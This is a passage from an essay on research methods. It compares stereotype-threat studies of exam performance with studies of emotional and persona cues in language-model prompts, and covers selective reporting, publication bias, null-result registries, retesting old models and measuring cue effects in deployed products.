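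The 8.00% for the simpler tasks also matches an average of best-phrase gains. With the average phrase instead, the gain is about 2.2%. The best phrase differed between the two sets of tasks. The sentence about the user's career did best on the simpler tasks but poorly on BIG-Bench. The best phrase on BIG-Bench also asked for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the answer, which could help a model for reasons unrelated to emotion.

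Selection had an even stranger effect on the results for TruthfulQA, the benchmark about misconceptions. Li and colleagues report average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness over three models. These figures match the percentage-point gains from choosing the best phrase separately for each model and measure. With the average phrase, truthfulness rose by only about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5. One phrase made Vicuna 100% truthful and 0% informative, presumably because Vicuna avoided giving any real answer. Reporting the best result on each measure separately hides that a user can't get both gains at once.

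The paper also includes a study in which 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and they rated the answers written with emotional prompts 10.9% higher on average. This result doesn't depend on benchmark averages, but it comes from only 30 pairs of answers, and having more raters doesn't make up for having so few answers.

### How much luck the best phrase needs

The best of several phrases will appear to raise accuracy even if none of them works. Suppose 11 phrases have no effect, and a researcher measures each one's accuracy difference with a standard error of 3 points, which is roughly what a test of 200 questions gives. The highest of 11 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.59 standard errors above the centre, so the best phrase will appear to raise accuracy by an average of 1.59 × 3, or about 4.8 points. About a quarter of the time, it will also be statistically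 significant when tested on its own.

| Useless phrases tried | Apparent gain from the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 11 | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

The worst of the 11 phrases will appear to lower accuracy by the same 4.8 points. One researcher could therefore report that emotional language raises a model's accuracy, and another that it lowers it, using the same ineffective phrases and the same answers.

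These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the researcher compares all 11 phrases with a single run of the comparison prompt, and that run contributes half of the random variance in each difference, the best phrase will look about 3.4 points better instead of 4.8. But if the comparison run scores low by chance, all 11 phrases will look helpful, and averaging over them won't remove the error.

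As with any pilot, choosing the best phrase is fine if the researcher then measures it again on new questions.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* They added first-person sentences expressing six emotions, such as fear or anger, to questions from six benchmarks and tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They show the result for every emotion. Most of the changes are close to zero, though they vary more on questions about social situations, and no emotion helped consistently. Stronger wording ("I am extremely afraid") made only a modest further difference on medical questions.

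They then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. They trained it on the benchmarks' training questions and tested it on separate ones, so luck in the training data could not inflate its score. It gave more reliable gains than any fixed approach they compared it with, which suggests that some differences between emotions are predictable, even though the emotions' average effect is small. A user who types the same emotional sentence before every question shouldn't expect those gains.

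### Why selection in prompt research is harder to detect

Few meta-analyses of cues in prompts exist, and the usual tests for publication bias would work poorly in them. Egger's test needs studies with a range of standard errors. In psychology, these vary because laboratories recruit different numbers of people, but many teams testing prompts use the same benchmark with the same number of questions. If twenty papers all use the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, their standard errors will be similar and their points will lie in a narrow band across the funnel plot, whether or not other results went unpublished. The papers also share questions and often models, so their results are not independent.

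Selection can also work in both directions. A paper about stereotype threat was more interesting if scores fell, but a paper about prompts can attract attention with either a large rise or a large fall. Suppose many teams test cues that have no effect, with a standard error of 3 points, and only the significant results are published. Half of the papers will report rises averaging about 7 points, and the other half will report falls of the same size. Every paper will be misleading, but the overall average will be close to zero and the funnel plot will be symmetrical, so Egger's test will usually be non-significant. To detect the selection, a reader would have to notice that the middle of the funnel is empty.

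Unpublished trials on AI models also take much less work than unpublished studies of people. A graduate student who commented on Schimmack's post had spent years trying to reproduce a reported effect of stereotype threat on women's driving. The student tested 362 women for two hours each, found no effect and had not published the result. A supervisor, an ethics committee or the participants might remember such a study. A researcher who tries 11 phrases on 200 questions needs only 2,200 short answers from a model, and if she deletes the file, nobody else will know about the trial.

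### Questions for a paper and for a set of papers

A reader can't recover trials that nobody recorded, but some questions make selection easier to spot. For a single paper:

- How many wordings, models, benchmarks and outcome measures did the researchers try, and do they report the results for all of them?
- Is the main figure an average over the wordings, or the best or worst one?
- If the researchers picked one wording, did they test it again on new questions?
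- How large is the change in points, and was the starting score close to zero or to guessing?
- Is the estimate only just large enough to be significant? One such result is common, but several in the same paper are suspicious.
- Did a public plan name this comparison as the main test before the results existed?

A set of papers needs a different list:

- Do the large or preregistered studies find the same effect as the small ones?
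- Are there more significant results than studies of this size should produce? With 22 people per group and a true d of −0.2, about two of 20 should be significant, so 15 would be a strong sign of selection.
- How many independent sets of people, questions or models do the papers really contain?
- Did the reviewers ask for unpublished results, and do those differ from the published ones?
- Do several methods of correcting for selection agree? If not, the range of their answers is more honest than any one of them.
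- Could the small studies have used a stronger cue or a more suitable test?

It also helps to check citations, because published null results can still be hard to find. By Schimmack's count, researchers had cited the 1995 paper about 44 times as often as a 2004 article by Stricker and Ward, which did not find the effect in two much larger experiments during real tests.

### What a public record of null results would hold

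Stricker and Ward report that Steele told them in 1997 about an unpublished pilot study in which asking Black students about their ethnicity did not affect their scores when the test was described as a measure of ability. In the published experiment, the question did lower scores, but the test was not described that way. The results may differ because a test of ability could already be threatening without the question. But as Schimmack points out, showing that the description matters would require directly testing the interaction between the description and the question. If both studies had been published, other researchers could have run that test years earlier.

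A useful entry would be short enough that people actually fill it in. The table shows an invented one for a language model.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Telling the model that the user is angry lowers accuracy. |
| Exact prompts | "I am very angry." and "I am at my desk.", each placed before the question |
| Model, dates and settings | Model A, exact version name; 3 to 5 March 2027; default settings |
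| Items | 1,500 named maths questions, one run with each prompt |
| Result | −0.4 points, 95% interval from −2.3 to 1.5 |
| Check that the study could detect a fall | An irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 4.1 points |
| Everything else tried | Six other wordings on 200 questions each, with all six results |
| Status | Planned in advance; no paper intended |
| Files | All answers and the scoring program |

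The line for everything else tried matters most, because it shows whether the researchers chose this wording for its result.

A record of only null results would also be selective, because people who doubt a claim have more reason to contribute than people who believe it. The record would be more useful if researchers opened an entry before collecting data and added the result afterwards, whatever it was. An entry with no result would still show that somebody had started a study. For language models, the program that sends the prompts could open the entry and log each wording automatically, so recording a failed trial would take no extra effort.

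## Moving from an experiment to models in use

Even a complete record of trials would mostly describe laboratory tests that had no consequences for anyone. Schools want to know what happens in real exams, and companies want to know what happens when people use their models. An effect that is real in an experiment can make almost no difference in either setting.

### What a laboratory effect can't explain

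In *Unjustified generalization*, Yoel Inbar argues that even if a stereotype threat experiment replicated every time, with a large effect, it couldn't explain why groups score differently on real exams. It would show only that the effect exists with the test items and setting that the researchers chose. To explain a real gap, they would also need to know how often exams create similar conditions, and how strongly.

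Suppose a blatant cue lowers women's scores by 0.5 standard deviations, but only 5% of women taking an exam encounter a similar cue. The average loss across all women taking the exam is then 0.025 standard deviations. If women score 0.2 standard deviations below men on that exam, such cues account for an eighth of the gap.

Shewach, Sackett and Quint (2019), in *Stereotype Threat Effects in Settings With Features Likely Versus Unlikely*, estimated how large the effect might be in real testing. Their meta-analysis covered 212 experiments on adults (Dolan, 2019, *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*). In some of those experiments, researchers told women that women usually do worse on the test, which an examiner would hardly ever say. When Shewach and colleagues kept only conditions that could occur in high-stakes testing, 45 samples with 3,532 people remained,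 and the average effect was −0.14. In the few studies that used real tests or gave people an incentive to do well, it was between 0 and −0.14.

They also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be closer to zero. But an effect of −0.14 could still matter. If 20% of candidates would normally pass an exam, a fall of that size would reduce the pass rate to about 16%.

Shewach and colleagues also estimated that true effects in the 45 samples varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.31. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one setting in eight would have an effect stronger than −0.5, and about one in three would have a positive effect. Shewach told Dolan that the team questioned only whether stereotype threat systematically affects scores on high-stakes tests, not whether it exists. Fewer than 10% of the studies had offered an incentive, so there is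 the least evidence for the conditions closest to real exams.

### Asking about gender before a real exam

Many American exams have asked candidates for their race and gender just before the first question. Steele and Aronson's fourth study suggested that this could lower Black students' scores. ETS, an organisation that runs such exams, tested this on real candidates in two experiments. *The Challenge of Stereotype Threat for the Testing Community* (Stricker, 2008) describes the experiments, which Stricker and William Ward published in 2004.

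The first experiment used the Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus AB exam, which can earn high school students college credit. In 77 classes, 897 students answered the questions about race and gender before the exam, as usual. In another 77 classes, 755 students did not get the questions beforehand. The second experiment used a community college's course placement tests for new students. It compared 709 students who got the questions with 632 who took the tests in different weeks and didn't.

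Stricker and Ward concluded that the questions had no effect of practical importance on Black students or women. Stricker and Ward (1998) reported in *Inquiring About Examinees' Ethnicity and Sex* that the questions didn't noticeably change how long students worked on the placement tests either.

Their conclusion depended on a strict standard. A result had to be statistically significant overall, remain significant after a Bonferroni correction and exceed minimum effect sizes. Danaher and Crandall (2008), in *Stereotype threat in applied settings re-examined*, dropped the correction and halved one of the minimum sizes. By this looser standard, women did worse in calculus when asked about their gender first, while men did slightly better. Danaher and Crandall calculated that asking afterwards would shrink the difference between the sexes by 33% and lead to more than 4,700 additional American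 women a year getting credit for the course.

Stricker and Ward replied that their critics had focused on women and maths, although the experiments also covered race and verbal ability, and that the effect was small by the usual guidelines. Danaher and Crandall have the better argument about size, because moving a question takes almost no effort, so even a small gain would be worth having. But an easy remedy doesn't make the effect more likely to be real. A similar pattern appeared in the placement battery's reading test but not in its maths tests. A stereotype about women and maths can't explain that pattern, which points to chance or some other effect of the questions.

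Inglis and O'Hagan tested the claim again in British schools in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* (2022). They used the 2019 Junior Mathematical Challenge, a national competition mainly for pupils aged 11 to 13. Over the previous decade, boys had scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher than girls on average. The standard answer sheet asked for gender at the start, so the researchers printed a second version that asked at the end, and teachers handed out the two versions in a random order. The final sample was 719 girls and 450 boys at five schools.

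Girls who stated their gender first scored 47.3 on average, and girls who stated it last scored 45.0. This difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction, but it was not significant. It was 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval about −0.03 to 0.27), so any harm to these girls was probably very small. The preregistered test of the interaction was also not significant (p = .469), but it was less precise. It would usually have detected a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the effects on girls and boys, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

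The usual objections don't explain the result well. Pupils correctly answered only 49% of the questions they attempted, so the test was hard. Leaving out one school, a high-achieving girls' school, made no difference. Inglis and O'Hagan acknowledge that their pupils were younger than the American students, that less was at stake and that 23 years had passed. They couldn't determine whether the calculus result was a false positive or the effect depends on one of these differences.

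Steele, Spencer and Aronson objected in 2002 that a real exam threatens everyone, and their objection applies to all three experiments. Stricker answers that nobody had measured how threatened candidates feel. The nearest evidence he cites is a survey of people who had just taken the business school admissions test. Fewer than 20% of any group thought others underestimated their ability, and the share was about the same for minority and white candidates and for women and men. But someone can worry about a stereotype without thinking others underestimate her, so the survey is only indirect evidence. Even if the objection is right, moving the question would be a poor remedy.

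### Evidence that the threat matters outside the laboratory

Other field studies did find that changing the situation raised scores. In a 2003 experiment by Good, Aronson and Inzlicht, college students mentored 138 seventh-graders, mostly Black or Hispanic, for a school year. The mentors taught that intelligence can grow, that everyone finds the move to a new school hard, or both, while a comparison group learned about the dangers of drugs. Girls taught any of these lessons about intelligence or changing schools did better on the state maths test than girls in the comparison group. Stricker accepts that this may show stereotype threat in a real exam, although the sample was small. The lessons could also have helped for other reasons, perhaps by making pupils work harder.

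*Problems in the pipeline* (Good, Aronson and Harder, 2008), a later field experiment, studied students in high-level university maths courses. According to EPWS's *Stereotype Threat Affects Women in High-Level Math Courses*, women did as well as men under normal conditions and better than men when the test was described as free of gender differences. The description may simply have encouraged them, as with the message to the Dutch comparison pupils.

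Another approach compares students' exam scores with their later grades. If stereotype threat lowers the scores, the grades should be higher than the scores predict. Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2004 with 49,374 students at 13 universities. Stricker reports that women got higher English grades than their SAT maths scores predicted, as the theory implies. But their grades were also higher than their SAT verbal scores predicted, even though there is no negative stereotype about women's verbal ability. Black students' grades were generally lower than their scores predicted.

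That result isn't decisive, because the threat might lower grades as well as test scores. Luck on the day also affects test scores, and it accounts for more of the high scores in a group with a lower average. So we would expect such a group to do somewhat worse later than its scores predict, even without any threat.

*Latent Ability* (Walton and Spencer, 2009) reports two meta-analyses with 18,976 students from five countries. In conditions designed to reduce the threat, students from stereotyped groups did better than other students with the same past performance. Walton and Spencer compare the stereotyped students' earlier results to a runner's time into a headwind, which underestimates how fast the runner is.

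This is important evidence because luck in the earlier scores would push the result the other way. In a comment under Murphy's essay, the co-author, evidently Spencer, says that briefs to the US Supreme Court about stereotype threat relied mainly on this paper. But the analysis combined laboratory experiments with school programmes. If small published experiments exaggerate how much a reassuring instruction helps, the meta-analysis will exaggerate it too. The school programmes may also have worked for other reasons.

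Unlike experiments, surveys can show how common the worry is in ordinary life. *Stereotype Threat and Academic Performance* (Massey and Fischer, 2005) used a survey of nearly 4,000 students at 28 American colleges and universities. Its measures of stereotype threat predicted lower grades among minority students, partly because some students responded to the stereotype by caring less about academic success. *Stereotype Threat at Work* (von Hippel, Kühner and colleagues, 2024) combined 61 samples totaling 40,134 people and found a similar pattern. Workers who reported more threat tended to be more exhausted, less satisfied and worse at their jobs.

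Both studies are much larger than the early experiments, and the people in them faced real consequences. But neither study assigned the threat at random. A student with poor grades may start to worry about confirming a stereotype, or an unfriendly department may cause both the worry and the poor grades. So the surveys are good evidence that the worry accompanies real problems, but weaker evidence that it causes them.

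### Whether the effect has faded

The calculus exam was in 1996 and the British competition in 2019, so both results could be correct if the stereotype weakened in between. As some support, Inglis and O'Hagan cite studies that ask children to draw a scientist, which suggest that American children's stereotypes about gender and science have weakened.

The forthcoming meta-analysis that Murphy cites, in which the effect declined for women but not for Black people, could be stronger evidence. It is a registered report, and we would expect its pattern if only the stereotype about women had weakened. But study quality may also have improved faster in research on women, since most of the large preregistered studies so far concern women or girls and maths. If better methods shrink exaggerated effects, the estimate for women would fall first even if neither stereotype had changed. To separate the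 two explanations, researchers need to compare studies of similar size and quality from different years. They could also measure how strongly people hold the stereotype now and check whether the effect is larger where the stereotype is stronger.

Researchers can repeat a test on an old language model if someone has kept the model, but they can't retest the 1996 calculus students as they were then.

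### Checking an old result about a model

If a 2023 study found that a cue lowered accuracy, but the cue has no effect on the newest model, the finding may have been true of the original model only, or it may have been false from the start. To find out which, researchers need to retest the original model as well, on both the old questions and new ones.

| Original model, new questions | Current model, new questions | Most likely explanation |
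|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The effect was real and persists. |
| Accuracy falls | No meaningful fall | The effect was real and has lapsed. |
| No meaningful fall | No meaningful fall | The original result was chance, or applied only to the original questions. |
| No meaningful fall | Accuracy falls | The original result was probably wrong, and the new one needs its own confirmation. |

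Researchers can report "no meaningful fall" in performance only if the confidence interval excludes the smallest effect of interest. To conclude that an effect found in an earlier model is absent from the current one, they should also test the difference between the two models directly. They may need harder questions for the current model to avoid a ceiling effect.

The first step is to repeat the original study exactly, with the same questions, prompts, settings and scoring. If accuracy with the comparison prompt differs from the published figure by more than chance would explain, something besides the cue has changed. The company may have updated the service, or the new team may have set up the test differently. The team should reproduce the published figure before trying the new questions.

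This is easiest with models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are public, because anyone can keep a copy. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B as well as ChatGPT-3.5, so other researchers can rerun the Llama part of the study without OpenAI's help. When a company withdraws a model that was available only through its service, researchers can no longer test it. If the original answers survive, others can still check them for scoring errors, but they can't find out whether the model would give similar answers again. Researchers who study a commercial model could therefore include at least one open model and publish every answer.

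### What evidence from use would look like

The average accuracy users get depends on how common a cue is as well as on the size of its effect. A persona that lowers accuracy by 30 points but appears in one request in a thousand reduces the average by 0.03 points. A writing style that lowers accuracy by 1 point and appears in 40% of requests reduces it by 0.4 points.

A company's system prompt may run to several pages, and one sentence about the user might have less influence there than in a short test prompt. Similarly, the study by Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that single traits had much less influence within a full description. Researchers should therefore test the prompt that a product actually uses.

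Some studies already change users' messages in ways that resemble how real people write. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language. The models then gave less accurate treatment advice and more often told patients to manage their condition themselves. The researchers added the changes themselves, so the study doesn't show how often real messages contain them. It also doesn't show what patients would do with the advice.

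Comparing real users directly can be misleading. People who make many typing errors may also ask about different illnesses or leave out important details, so the model could do worse on their messages for reasons unrelated to the errors. A company can avoid much of this problem by replaying real requests:

1. Draw a random sample of requests from users who have agreed to research, and remove anything that identifies them.
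2. Count how many contain the cue, in total and for each group of users.
3. Write a second version of each of those requests that leaves out the cue and keeps everything else.
4. Run both versions with the product's own system prompt, tools and settings.
5. Have people who can't see which version they are reading mark the answers.

Stricker notes that researchers couldn't and shouldn't tell students taking the SAT that it isn't really a test. But they can replay a request to a model with any changes they like, because the replay doesn't affect users.

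Replay works less well for long conversations, because users would have responded differently to a different answer. They might notice a mistake and ask again, which would make the harm smaller than a one-question test suggests. In a long task that the model does alone, mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. If a cue lowers the success rate of each step from 99% to 98.5%, the chance of finishing the task falls from about 82% to 74%. This drop of about 8 percentage points is much larger than the half a percentage point that a test of single steps would show.

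To measure this, researchers need to record how whole tasks ended, such as whether the program worked or the student could solve the next problem alone. Satisfaction ratings are a weaker measure, because a user who doesn't know the subject may be happy with a wrong answer. The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial in the product. The company could remove the cue from half of the conversations that contain it before the model sees them, then compare the outcomes.

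### When a small average fall matters

Suppose a tutoring service answers a million questions a month, and 2% of them contain a certain cue. The model gets 90% of questions right without the cue and 85% with it. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 85%, or 89.9%. The 5-point fall lowers the average by only 0.1 points, but it adds 1,000 wrong answers a month.

The effect on each user depends on who sends those messages. The table assumes that every user asks 50 questions a month.

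| | Cue spread evenly over all users | Cue in every message from 2% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy for users who send the cue | 89.9% | 85% |
| Extra wrong answers for each of those users | 1 every 20 months | 2.5 a month |

In the first case, hardly anyone would notice. In the second, the affected students get 7.5 wrong answers a month instead of 5. If the cue is a way of writing common among people who learned English as a second language, the service is teaching those students less well, even though its overall accuracy barely changes.

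The company would also struggle to detect the problem from that overall figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point fall between two periods, it would have to mark about 1.4 million answers from each. If it compared messages with and without the cue, it would need only about 700 of each to detect the 5-point fall, and probably fewer if it ran the same messages with and without it. The company should therefore choose a smallest effect of interest for each group of users as well as for the overall average.
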